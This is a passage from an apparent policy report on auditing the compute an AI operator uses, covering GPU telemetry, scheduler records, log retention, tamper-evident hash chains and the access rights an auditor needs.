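| Device telemetry | Whether GPUs were busy, and roughly how hard they worked | The purpose of the work | Threshold, pause, full account, and any claim in FLOP |
| Run record | Which jobs belong together and what they were for | That the description is true | Run total, threshold, share, pause, full account |
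| Outages and maintenance | Why GPUs were unavailable | That nobody used them anyway | Threshold, share, full account |
| Cloud bills and contracts | How much capacity the operator rented or sold | How the GPUs spent the billed hours | Customer limit, and any claim that covers rented GPUs |
| Facility power | Whether total activity fits the other records | Which job or GPU used the power | Threshold, full account |
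| Administrator actions | Who changed a record, and when | Changes made outside the logged systems | All six |

For a small claim, the operator can leave out some of these records. For example, a company that wants to confirm the size of one run on rented GPUs doesn't need the data center's power meter readings. But for a full account, leaving out any of the first five records will usually leave more hours unexplained.

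### What the GPU readings mean

Most dashboards display a percentage labelled "GPU utilization". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in the latest sample period during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The percentage doesn't depend on how much of the chip the kernels occupied or how much arithmetic they did, so it doesn't measure the share of the chip's capacity in use.

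An A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that carry out a kernel's instructions. If a kernel kept one SM continuously busy and left the other 107 idle, GPU utilization would still read 100%. In large training jobs, utilization can also read 100% while a GPU waits for data from another node, because the waiting kernel is still running.

When someone converts hours to FLOP, "utilization" must mean the share of the peak rate achieved. If a training job has an MFU of 40% but the operator enters the dashboard's 100%, the result is two and a half times too high. This error wouldn't hide a run that exceeded a threshold, but it would overstate how much compute the operator used for safety.

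NVIDIA's *Profiling* documents hardware counters that give better readings and are available through DCGM, the company's monitoring tool for data-centre GPUs. One of them, SM activity, is the fraction of time that an SM had at least one warp (a group of threads that run together) active, averaged over all SMs. It would be 0.9% in the example with one busy SM. A warp counts as active even when it is only waiting for memory, so NVIDIA describes a value of 0.8 (80%) or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use.

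Tensor activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units were active, is a closer measure of arithmetic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of a language model's floating-point operations, so tensor activity covers most of what an auditor wants to count. The related "FP16 activity" reading can mislead an auditor because it leaves out 16-bit work on the tensor units, and so can stay low throughout a 16-bit training run.

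Even tensor activity can overstate how much computation a GPU did. In a test that NVIDIA describes, an A100 with tensor activity of about 93% did about 253 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 81% of the chip's rated peak of 312 trillion. A reduced clock speed could explain such a gap, because tensor activity is a share of cycles, and a GPU that is hot or short of power runs through fewer cycles each second. The operator should therefore record clock speed and numerical precision too, and the auditor should treat any FLOP figure from these counters as an estimate.

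How software collects a reading can matter as much as how the metric is defined. By default, the cluster software in Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* collects GPU readings every 10 seconds, so a utilization figure based on a sixth of a second covers only a sixtieth of the time. That is probably fine for a training run that lasts weeks, but poor for irregular work. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) describes an interface that calculates its metrics from continuously running counters, so it misses no bursts of load. Its raw counters are not available and its samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, but neither restriction should be a problem for an auditor.

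The operator should keep blank readings as blanks and log each pause in DCGM's profiling. When an engineer pauses profiling to use another tool, the affected readings become blank for every GPU under that monitoring service. If the operator's database stores these blanks as zeros, GPUs that nobody was measuring will look idle. Some chips can't measure certain metrics together, and DCGM can also return false zeros when it alternates between those metrics quickly.

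Cumulative energy readings can help fill such gaps. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists the fields its fleet-monitoring service collects, includes the total energy a GPU has used since the driver was last loaded. If the readings stop for three hours, the difference between the totals before and after still gives the energy used in those hours, provided nobody reloaded the driver in between. This field is easy to keep, and I expect it would settle many small disputes.

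These logs are enough to audit an operator that makes mistakes or cuts corners, but they may not catch one that is determined to cheat. Monfared and colleagues point out that anyone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters on an H100.

### One identifier for each attempt

The records are of little use unless the auditor can connect them. The operator should give an identifier to every attempt, meaning one continuous period in which a job held a set of GPUs. Under that identifier, the allocation log lists the user, the project, the GPUs and the attempt's run. Each run's record lists all of the run's attempts. Telemetry records the GPU's electronic ID and the time, which together identify the attempt, and the inventory matches the electronic ID to the serial number on the physical chip. An auditor can then trace a serial number to the purpose the chip was used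 for, or work in the other direction.

A combination of cluster name, job number and start time is a workable identifier for a job. The job number alone is not enough because an administrator of Slurm, a widely used scheduler, can reset the numbering so that two jobs have the same number. According to Ubuntu's copy of the manual for Slurm's reporting command, a request for that number returns only the most recent job. The auditor should insist on Slurm's "duplicates" option, which shows the other records.

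Auditors can also easily overcount GPU use, because Slurm keeps extra records for the steps inside a job, and adding them to the job's own record counts the same GPUs twice. *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a set of working notes from Old Dominion University, recommends counting only records whose raw job number is a whole number.

Shared GPUs cause a larger error. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports ten training runs whose durations add up to 105.33 hours, although all of them took place within 11.19 hours on a shared machine. Complete allocation records are unavailable, so the paper assumes that the runs shared one GPU throughout and reports 11.19 GPU-hours. On that assumption, adding up the durations would overstate the compute by a factor of about nine. To prevent this error, the allocation log has to identify the GPUs assigned to each job. The copy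 of the manual at linuxmanpag.es lists a field for allocated resources, but that field holds only quantities, such as eight GPUs. For jobs that take whole nodes, the list of nodes is enough to identify the GPUs. For jobs that share a node, the operator has to run a small script at the start of each job to save the GPU IDs.

The operator should make the scheduler reject any job that has no run identifier, since people rarely label old jobs accurately. The labels also need protection after the job ends. According to SchedMD's documentation for Slurm's account manager, an administrator can modify a job's resources, comment and accounting label, and a coordinator, usually an account manager, can move jobs to another account. Some changes are legitimate, such as correcting a job that a researcher assigned to the wrong project. But someone could use the same command on the last day of a quarter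 to move a product run into the safety project, and the auditor can spot this only if the log of administrator actions includes the old value.

### One training job through every record

Suppose the example operator trains a model on 512 GPUs, spread across 64 nodes with eight GPUs each. The job starts at 06:00 on 10 May. At 04:00 on 12 May a GPU on node 37 fails, and the whole job crashes because the GPUs depend on one another's results. Slurm puts the job back in the queue under the same job number. At 05:00 it starts again with node 112 in place of node 37, loads a checkpoint saved at 02:00, and finishes at 08:00 on 14 May.

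The allocation log should contain two attempts. The first held 512 GPUs for 46 hours (23,552 GPU-hours) and the second held 512 for 51 hours (26,112), so the job used 49,664 allocated GPU-hours. If the auditor's export contains only the latest record for each job number, it will omit the first attempt, which is 47% of the total.

The run record lists one run with two attempts, the second starting from the 02:00 checkpoint. The GPUs therefore repeated two hours of work, or 1,024 GPU-hours. Whether those hours count depends on the claim, but the auditor needs to be able to separate them. Without the run record, a crash can make it look as if there was a second, smaller run. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports a real case in which reboots split eight of 36 training runs, leaving 44 worker records.

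Device telemetry shows high tensor activity on all 512 GPUs until 04:00, then a serious fault code on one GPU in node 37 and a sudden fall in activity and power on all the others. From 04:20 to 04:50, an engineer pauses profiling on node 37 to run a diagnostic tool. The node's readings for that half-hour are blank, and the log of administrator actions has a matching entry. After 05:00, the 504 GPUs outside node 37 are busy again, along with the eight in node 112.

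According to the outage record, node 37 was out of service from 04:00 on 12 May until 16:00 on 13 May. All eight of its GPUs were unavailable for those 36 hours, a total of 288 GPU-hours, although only one GPU was broken. After the repair, the inventory lists one serial number as removed and another as added, so the total stays at 10,000. An auditor who had only a list of every serial number seen during the period would count 10,001 GPUs.

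If each GPU's draw fell by 500 watts at the crash, the site's consumption fell by about 256 kilowatts. The power meter readings can show that something large stopped at 04:00, but not which job it was. If the operator rents the cluster, its bill will probably include all these hours whether or not the GPUs were running, perhaps with a credit for node 37.

The remaining 504 GPUs were healthy but not allocated to any job between 04:00 and 05:00, so the operator needs separate evidence to account for those 504 GPU-hours.

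### Evidence for idle and out-of-service hours

The compute balance subtracts idle time and outages as well as training and inference, so an operator that can report idle hours without evidence can hide a run in them. For example, 2 million unsupported idle hours could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs about 1.4 million hours at the 8-bit peak.

A GPU can be in use even when its allocation log is empty, because an administrator can log in to a node and start a program without going through the scheduler. To confirm that it was idle, the auditor should also see SM activity near zero, little memory in use and power at the idle level. At this scale, the site's power readings are useful too. If a GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 600 in training, two million GPU-hours of hidden training would use about 1,000 megawatt-hours more than two million idle GPU-hours, an average of 460 kilowatts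 over the 90 days.

Out-of-service hours are harder to check from a node's own data, because a node sends no telemetry when it is switched off or when someone has switched off its monitoring. SchedMD's documentation describes event records for nodes that are down or drained (withdrawn from use), but these records prove only that the scheduler was not sending jobs to those nodes. The auditor needs evidence from outside the node, such as a power reading for the rack, a repair ticket or the supplier's record of a returned part. The event records leave out nodes that are still "draining" (finishing their current jobs before leaving service), and those hours count as job time.

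GPUs can also be idle while allocated. The allocated hours in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) include resources left idle at the end of jobs that run several experiments. The paper labels each figure in its compute table as estimated, measured or allocated, and does not add up rows that mix estimates with measurements. Operators could usefully do the same. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* leaves "idle reservations" and "post-experiment occupancy processes" out of its total. The second term presumably refers to programs that held the GPUs after the work was done.

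A share claim based on allocation has a loophole. An operator that promised to allocate 20% of its GPU-hours to safety research could let the safety team's jobs hold GPUs and do nothing, and the allocation log would still support the claim. Telemetry would show that the GPUs were idle, but the claim would still be true as worded, so a client who cares about work done should add a minimum activity level to the claim.

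### How DynaCell combined two kinds of record

Kalinin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a good public example of this kind of accounting, though no outside auditor was involved. In *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*, they trained models to predict how fluorescent labels in a cell would look, using images taken without the labels. They worked out their compute use by combining records from Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker in which researchers log training runs, with records from Slurm.

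On 5 August 2026 the tracker held 309 training attempts. The team multiplied each attempt's duration by its number of GPUs, so one hour on four GPUs counted as four GPU-hours.

| Records | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Training attempts whose logging ended cleanly | 15,122.7 |
| Crashed attempts | 1,282.9 |
| Failed attempts | 444.8 |
| Seven attempts still running on 5 August | 656.0 |
| 839 prediction jobs, from Slurm | 5,584.7 |
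| Total | at least 23,091.2 |

The rows add up to 23,091.1, and the difference is presumably rounding. Nearly a quarter of the total comes from prediction jobs, which the tracker's training records did not include. Crashed and failed attempts make up about 10% of the training hours, so counting only successful runs would also have fallen well short.

Kalinin and colleagues also checked the tracker's labels against each run's planned length and Slurm's records. Weights & Biases marks a run "finished" when the logger shuts down cleanly, even if the run hasn't reached its goal. The team found runs that had stopped early because someone cancelled them or they ran out of time.

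The reported total is a lower bound because it leaves out work logged in an older tracker workspace that was no longer accessible, jobs submitted by other users, and evaluation and preparation jobs that couldn't be recognised from their names. A project field covering all users would have identified the other users' jobs, and a run identifier on every job would have identified the evaluation and preparation jobs.

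A lower bound is enough to support a claim that the project used at least 20,000 accelerator-hours, but not a claim that it used at most 25,000, because the missing records could easily cover more hours than the difference. The total also mixes six types of GPU, from the A40 to the H200, so converting it to FLOP requires a breakdown by type. An auditor could ask the team for that breakdown, because the records list the hardware used.

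### The burden, and what the operator can keep private

Much of this data already exists. Heim and colleagues think the data cloud providers can already get is probably enough to estimate a workload's compute and recognise whether it is, say, a large training run. Storage is not a serious obstacle. For the example operator, one-minute averages of ten readings from 10,000 GPUs come to about 13 billion values over 90 days, or roughly 100 gigabytes before compression.

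The operator has some new work to do. It may have to switch on the better activity readings, which NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes as an optional addition to standard utilization in its Run:ai cluster software. It also has to save GPU IDs for shared nodes and get researchers to fill in run records. Researchers will resent the run records most, particularly if they launch hundreds of small experiments a week. A sensible concession is to allow one record per batch of small jobs, as long as the total hours in all such batches stay well below the tolerance. Otherwise an operator could cut a large run into small pieces and file them under "miscellaneous".

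The more serious objection is confidentiality. A competitor who saw a full set of run records would learn which models the company is building, on what data and with which methods. But the auditor can do most of the arithmetic without those details.

The operator can record a cryptographic hash of code, datasets and checkpoints, which is a short fingerprint calculated from each file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from a hash, but an auditor who later asks to see a checkpoint can check that its hash matches the record. The hash of each attempt's starting checkpoint is especially important because it links the parts of a run that someone has split up.

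The operator can replace the names of users and projects with codes, provided that each person or project has the same code in every record. Plain hashes are a poor choice because anyone with a staff list can hash every name and look for matches. Random codes are safer if someone outside the research team holds the key. The auditor still needs each project's category in plain words, and needs to open a few projects to check that the categories are accurate. To check a customer limit, the auditor must also see customers' legal names and ownership, because the operator could otherwise count two affiliates as unrelated customers.

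The operator can leave out prompts, customer data, training text and most technical settings. Model size and the number of training tokens matter only if the auditor calculates FLOP from the architecture, and the auditor can then read them on the operator's premises without taking a copy. A pause claim needs more disclosure than a run total. Heim and colleagues caution that outsiders can't currently verify detailed properties of a workload, such as the type of training data, without direct access to code and data, and "deployment-focused" training is likely to be just as hard for them to recognise.

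There must also be limits on how much the operator averages its logs. One-minute averages for each GPU lose almost nothing that a compute audit needs. An auditor couldn't use a daily average for a whole cluster of 10,000 GPUs to distinguish 100 GPUs at full load from a change of one percentage point across all of them. The operator must keep exact start and end times, GPU counts and final job states. It must also keep serial numbers readable, because the auditor compares them with the supplier's delivery list.

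## How long to keep the logs and how to show they are unaltered

Many monitoring systems delete old readings automatically, so an operator may record every item in the minimum set and have nothing left to give the auditor. Before the audit period starts, the operator and the auditor therefore have to agree how long to keep each record. They also need a way to tell whether anyone has changed the records, because an operator that stores its own logs can edit them at any time before handing them over.

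### Working out the period

The oldest record in an audit has to last the longest. The example operator's audit period runs from 1 April to 29 June 2026. Suppose the auditor then needs 120 days to do the work and sign the opinion, and the contract gives the client another year to dispute it. The records from 1 April have to survive for:

90 days + 120 days + 365 days = 575 days, or about 19 months

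A 90-day retention policy is too short, even though it matches the audit period. It would start deleting April's records on 30 June, before the auditor had done any work.

Some claims also depend on compute used before the audit period. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January 2026 and finishes with a round of reinforcement learning in December 2027. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative compute, so the jobs from January 2026 still count. With 120 days for the audit and a year for disputes, the developer needs those first records until about April 2029. The developer couldn't have known that date in January 2026, so the retention period for records like these should run from an event, such as the last job that trained the model.

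If someone has already tested a model's compute for earlier periods and signed a figure, a later auditor can start from that figure and use the allocation log and run records to check what it includes. The raw GPU readings matter much less by then, so the operator can delete them sooner. If nobody has tested the figure, the operator should keep the readings until somebody does, at least for any model near a legal threshold.

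### What existing rules require

Legislators and standards bodies wrote the existing retention rules for other kinds of record, so an operator can borrow from them only in part.

The EU's AI Act requires documentation to be kept much longer than logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 (European Union, 2024) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The logs help people trace what a system did, but six months is far too short for the audit above. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires providers to keep technical and quality-management documents available to the authorities for ten years after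 the system goes on the market or into service.

Both periods need checking against the current consolidated text, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a compute audit, because it applies to the companies that develop the models. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. Under the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they keep descriptions of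 a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for the same ten-year period, and records of serious incidents for five years. The European Commission says this second chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

If a developer's documentation includes a figure for training compute, the developer should keep the run records behind it for as long as the figure itself. Otherwise, nobody will be able to check the figure for most of the ten years it is kept. The transparency chapter also requires signatories to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", a phrase that covers accidental changes better than fraud.

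US export rules are useful mainly for how they set the start of the retention period. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention*, companies must keep the required records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any known re-export or transfer. This suits goods that can change hands several times, such as GPUs. It is a sensible model for hardware inventories and for claims about how much compute a customer received, although Avellar and Grunewald found that the ordinary export rules don't require inventory logs.

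eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records* requires accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities to keep their papers for seven years after the audit ends, including significant material that conflicts with their conclusions. Compute auditors should follow nearly the same rule. For example, if a junior team member wrote a memo arguing that 300,000 "idle" GPU-hours looked like training, the auditor should keep the memo even if the signed opinion accepted those hours as idle.

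The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to write its rule on keeping audit records, in a section about destroying and fabricating evidence. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) explains that the agency first proposed five years, then chose seven to match the period that the new audit oversight board would have to require. The seven-year period is therefore a convention rather than a figure derived from how long disputes last.

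The SEC also decided that auditors need not copy all the client records they read. Similarly, a compute auditor who examines telemetry on the operator's premises won't have a copy of all of it, so the auditor's papers can't replace the operator's logs.

The closest equivalent for machine logs is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which requires businesses that handle card data to keep security logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The logs are kept this long because break-ins often go unnoticed for a long time, as an undeclared training run likely would. But the standard is about investigating intrusions, and its 12-month minimum is shorter than the 575 days in the example.

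| Rule | Minimum period | Start of the period | Closest record in a compute audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, system logs | 6 months | Creation of the log (implied) | Device telemetry |
| AI Act, documentation | 10 years | System's release or first use | Run records |
| EU code, model documentation | 10 years | Model's release | Run records |
| EU code, serious incidents | 5 years | Incident or its documentation, whichever is later | Reports of lost or altered logs |
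| US export records | 5 years | Latest of several events | Inventory and customer allocations |
| US audit papers | 7 years | End of the audit | Auditor's papers |
| Payment-card security logs | 12 months | Creation of the log (implied) | Telemetry and administrator actions |

### The cost of raw readings, and what averages lose

Telemetry is by far the largest of the records. If the example operator records 20 metrics for each GPU every 10 seconds and uses 8 bytes for each value, it makes 777,600 readings of each metric in 90 days:

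10,000 GPUs × 20 metrics × 777,600 readings × 8 bytes ≈ 1.24 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.24 TB

This is the size before compression, without timestamps or GPU identifiers. A full year comes to about 5 TB.

Expense is not a good reason for an operator to delete its raw readings early. In a calculation about a different kind of data, Baker and colleagues price a 2 TB drive at $90 and an hour on an H100 at $2. At those prices, the 90 days of readings would fill about $56 worth of drive, while the GPU time would cost $43.2 million. Backups, managed storage and search software cost much more than a bare drive, but even at a thousand times the drive's price, the total would be about 0.1% of the cost of the GPU time.

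Hourly averages would shrink the 1.24 TB to about 3.5 GB, but three very different hours can then look the same:

| What one GPU did from 14:00 to 15:00 | Its 360 ten-second activity readings | Hourly average |
|---|---|---|
| Served light customer traffic | All near 10% | 10% |
| Ran an undeclared job at full load for six minutes, then sat idle | 36 at 100%, 324 at 0% | 10% |
| Served light traffic for 12 minutes, then ran an undeclared job with its monitoring off | 72 near 10%, 288 blank | 10% |

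If every GPU in the cluster followed the second pattern all day, the undeclared work would total 2.16 million GPU-hours over the audit period, more than the 1.4 million needed for a 10^25 FLOP run at the 8-bit peak. Training a model this way would be very awkward, and minute-by-minute power readings would probably reveal it, but hourly averages alone would not.

Hourly averages are also poor evidence for a pause. Suppose an operator claims that training stopped at 18:00, but it stopped at 18:25. The average for that hour will be about 42% of the normal level. A different, less intensive job running for the whole hour could produce the same average.

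One-minute averages would distinguish all three patterns in the table, provided that missing readings are left blank. An operator that condenses its records further should at least keep the highest and lowest readings and the number of valid readings in each interval. The highest reading would reveal the six-minute job, and the count would reveal that the monitoring was off.

### A proposed schedule

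The periods below are a proposal for a commercial audit with the timetable above, and any longer legal period overrides them.

| Record | Proposed minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw telemetry | 12 months from recording, with the latest three months ready to search | Covers the audit period and the auditor's 120 days, with some slack |
| One-minute averages, with the number of valid readings | 24 months from recording | Covers the 575 days |
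| Allocation log, inventory, outages, bills, facility power and administrator actions | 5 years from the end of the audit period, or 2 years after the last training of any model they concern, whichever is later | Covers claims that span several audit periods |
| Run records | 10 years after the model's release, or as long as the allocation log if the company never releases it | Matches the EU's period for documentation |
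| Auditor's papers | 7 years after the auditor signs | Matches the US rule for financial audits |

Run records contain hashes of checkpoints, but an auditor can do little with a hash once the checkpoint is gone. The operator should therefore keep each run's starting and final checkpoints at least until the time for disputes has passed. It doesn't need to keep all the checkpoints in between.

The schedule also needs a deletion hold, an order to stop deleting particular records. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, once a US agency has requested a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written authorisation. This applies even after the five-year retention period ends. An audit contract can let the auditor and the client impose similar holds. The hold notice should identify the records, GPUs and dates it covers, and only the party that issued it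 should be able to lift it, in writing.

Suppose that on 20 March 2027 a former employee alleges that an undeclared run took place in the first week of April 2026. Under the proposed schedule, the raw telemetry for that week starts to expire on 1 April 2027. A hold would save all of it only if the operator's engineers can stop the automatic deletion within 12 days. They should practise this before the audit period begins. Copying the affected records to separate storage is usually safer than changing the settings of the whole database. The hold should also be narrow, because holding every log indefinitely would mean storing personal data the operator has no good reason to keep.

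### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets other people detect that someone has changed or deleted an entry, but it doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. Building one takes several steps, each addressing a weakness left by the previous one.

The operator first synchronises its clocks. If the scheduler's clock is three minutes behind the telemetry server's, a correctly reported job will appear to have kept its GPUs busy after it ended. The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies to use designated time servers that take their time from accepted outside sources. Companies must also restrict access to the time settings and log any changes, because attackers alter clocks to hide what they did.

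Each system numbers its log entries in order. If entry 4,812 is followed by entry 4,814, entry 4,813 is missing. Sequence numbers reveal accidental losses and careless deletions, but anyone who can edit the log can also renumber it.

A hash chain makes renumbering harder to hide. For each new entry, the software calculates a hash from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

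H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. Each hash depends on every earlier log entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

In a toy version, each check number comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the job's GPU-hours and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Check number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 064 |
| 2 | 512 | 960 |
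| 3 | 96 | 816 |
| 4 | 40 | 752 |

At noon the operator tells the auditor that the log has four entries and that the last check number is 752. That evening an engineer deletes the 512-hour job, renumbers the remaining entries and recalculates the chain. The new check numbers are 064, 544 and 848. The altered log is internally consistent, but it has three entries and ends in 848, so it no longer matches what the auditor received.

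The engineer could defeat this toy chain by adding a fake job of 816 GPU-hours at the end, which would restore the entry count to four and the last check number to 752. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry when the chain uses SHA-256.

As the example shows, someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the whole chain, and this can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of an old hash. The auditor or an independent timestamping service could hold these copies, and should record when each hash arrived. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so hourly deposits over 90 days come to 2,160 hashes, or about 69 kilobytes. Deposits should continue even in hours with no new entries, so that a missed deposit always needs an explanation.

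The operator can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last deposit, so it has up to an hour to do this if deposits are hourly and up to a week if they are weekly. Frequent deposits also help to locate a change. With hourly deposits, the auditor can restart the calculation from each deposited hash and test each hour separately, so one altered hour doesn't cast doubt on the hours after it. The auditor then knows roughly when the altered entries date from, but can't recover what they originally contained.

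The last step is to divide administrative access so that the people who run the scheduler can't edit the stored log or control the deposits. The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies to copy logs promptly to a central server or other media that is difficult to modify, and to use software that raises an alert when someone changes existing log data. It also requires them to detect and deal with logging failures. Cloud customers may already have some of these tools. For example, AWS's *Centralize and protect logs against tampering* recommends turning on log file validation in its CloudTrail service.

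For very large logs, a Merkle tree is more convenient than a simple chain. The software hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, called the root. The operator deposits the root. If the example operator stores one telemetry file per eight-GPU node per hour, it has 2.7 million files after 90 days. To prove that one of them was in the tree, it only has to give the auditor that file and about 22 hashes. The other files stay private, so a Merkle tree is especially useful when the auditor is allowed to see only a sample.

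Operators should correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry that describes the error, gives the correction and names the person making it. They should leave the original entry unedited, so that an auditor can see both versions and judge whether the change was reasonable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for tamper-evident logs only at its strictest level. But chaining and depositing hashes takes little effort, and it makes sense in ordinary commercial audits too, because it removes the easiest way to cheat, which is to edit the logs after the auditor has asked about them.

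### What an unaltered log can't prove

None of this shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a researcher labels a product run as safety research, the chain will preserve the false label. The chain also can't reveal a job that never entered the log, or readings that the operator forged before the logging software received them. If the chain starts in May, it can't show whether the operator changed April's entries before then.

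The auditor therefore has to compare the log with records from other sources. Tamper evidence makes that comparison stronger because the operator has to commit to each record early. An operator that plans to misreport a run has to make the allocation log, the telemetry and the power readings agree within the hour, before it knows which entries the auditor will choose. Adjusting all three a year later would be much easier.

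Some companies want to use hardware to verify the original entry. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), which sells software for protecting data during processing, announced TRACE, an open format for hardware-backed records of what software ran and under which policies. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators. The claims for TRACE come from the company's own press release, and a commercial audit shouldn't depend on it yet. Even if it works as described, the auditor still has to account for any GPUs that produced no record.

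### Privacy and zero data retention

The operator can replace most names in its logs with codes, but privacy law may still require it to delete an entry from a sealed log, which would break the chain.

The usual way to delete sensitive data without breaking the log's hash chain is to keep that data outside the chain. For example, the operator stores a person's name separately with a long random number, and puts only the hash of the two into the log. If the name must be deleted, the operator deletes both the name and the random number. The hash stays, so the chain can still be verified, but nobody can recover the name. The auditor can still see that the entry once had a name attached, so the operator should log the deletion and the reason for it.

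Prompts and answers are much more sensitive, since they can include medical records or trade secrets. An auditor needs them only to rerun some of the declared inference and check that the operator really ran the model it named. That need conflicts directly with "zero data retention" contracts, under which an AI company agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers. Baker and colleagues point out that some prominent AI companies offer this option, and they suggest five ways to reduce the conflict, which an operator can combine:

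1. Exempt customers with small amounts of data, and accept their word that the work was as declared. The auditor has to check a sample of them to make sure they really are small. Small customers might also fail to notice that a somewhat smaller model had answered them, which would make the compute figures less exact.
2. Let customers store their own data and submit it when the auditor asks. This is most practical for large organisations.
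3. Store the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if no discrepancies turn up.
4. Store it securely, for example encrypted in a guarded data centre, or in the customer's own country.
5. Store only a small random sample, chosen in a way that the auditor can verify.

These options were written for agreements between states, but most of them should carry over to commercial audits. The second probably fits zero-retention contracts best, because under it the AI company stores nothing. The others, except the exemption for small customers, still involve some storage, so the operator would need the customer's consent. Brief storage also changes the audit's timetable, because if the data is kept for three days, the auditor can't wait until the end of a 90-day period to test it.

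Random sampling is difficult because the operator must not control which data is kept. Baker and colleagues note that if the rule is to keep only data whose hash falls in a certain range, an operator could make tiny changes to the data until its hash fell inside or outside that range. They consider it more feasible for the operator to send the hashes to the auditor, who blindly picks some of them, and for the operator to keep the matching data. The operator could still behave differently if it learned the choice while the work was under way, so the auditor should pick only after receiving hashes of both the prompts and the answers.

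The sample can be small. If the operator secretly used a different model for 1% of its requests, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of those requests. The auditor would still need a test that could recognise them.

Cost is a minor consideration in deciding how long to keep the logs. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model on it, but the prices in their footnote give about 0.02% for one month's storage with a 70-billion-parameter model. Keeping the same data for a year would raise that to about 0.23%.

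If a customer refuses any storage, the operator can still report how long the customer's jobs ran and how active the GPUs were, but the auditor can't rerun the work. How much this matters depends on what share of the operator's GPU-hours such customers use. If they account for 5% of the example operator's available GPU-hours, the auditor can't rerun 1.08 million hours of reported inference. Even if all those hours were actually training, they would be too few on their own for a run of 10^25 FLOP at the GPUs' peak 8-bit speed. At 20%, the total would be 4.32 million hours, and the auditor would need other evidence that those GPUs were serving customers.

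## What access the auditor needs

A tamper-evident log is of little use to an auditor that sees only part of it, because an operator that chooses which parts to hand over can leave out an undeclared run without altering any entries. The auditor should therefore have its access rights written into the contract before starting work, while it can still turn the job down. Once the audit is under way, the operator can refuse a request and expect the auditor to finish anyway.

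### Rights to put in the contract

The last column uses the short names for the six kinds of claim.

| Right | What the contract should allow | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | The auditor searches the scheduler's database, telemetry and inventory directly, for all users | Threshold, pause, customer limit, full account: a job could be missing |
| Auditor-chosen samples | The auditor picks jobs, projects and checkpoints, and the operator produces their records within two days | Share: the operator could show only projects with correct labels |
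| Site visits | Entry to every listed site, sometimes at short notice | Full account, and any share of available hours: the GPU count depends on the operator's word |
| Private interviews | The auditor picks the staff, and no manager or company lawyer attends | Pause and share: logs rarely explain what a job was for |
| Direct confirmation | Cloud providers reply straight to the auditor about every account | Any claim that covers rented GPUs |
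| Earlier log versions | Backups, and the old values of changed labels | Share and pause: someone could have moved jobs between categories |
| Reporting refusals | The auditor can publish what it asked for and did not get | All six: readers can't tell a full audit from an obstructed one |

Read-only query access matters most for negative claims. Suppose an engineer exports the allocation log but includes only jobs marked "completed". Nothing in the file shows that the cancelled and failed jobs were left out. An auditor with query access can count jobs by cluster, user and final state, and would quickly notice the gap.

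The auditor's login must be able to see every user's jobs. The Slurm scheduler has a setting that hides other users' jobs from ordinary accounts, so a query can return a partial list without any warning. To test for this, people on several teams can submit small jobs, and the auditor can check that all of them appear in the query results. Operators may prefer to provide a copy of the database, because heavy queries can slow a live scheduler. A copy is fine if the auditor can compare its job counts and latest entries with those in the live system.

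An auditor is more likely to find mislabelled projects if it chooses the sample itself. If the operator has 200 projects and has mislabelled 12, a random sample of 20 has about a 73% chance of including at least one of the 12. If the operator picks the 20, the chance can be zero. The auditor should announce its choices late and allow little time to respond, since a week is long enough for the operator to alter a run record.

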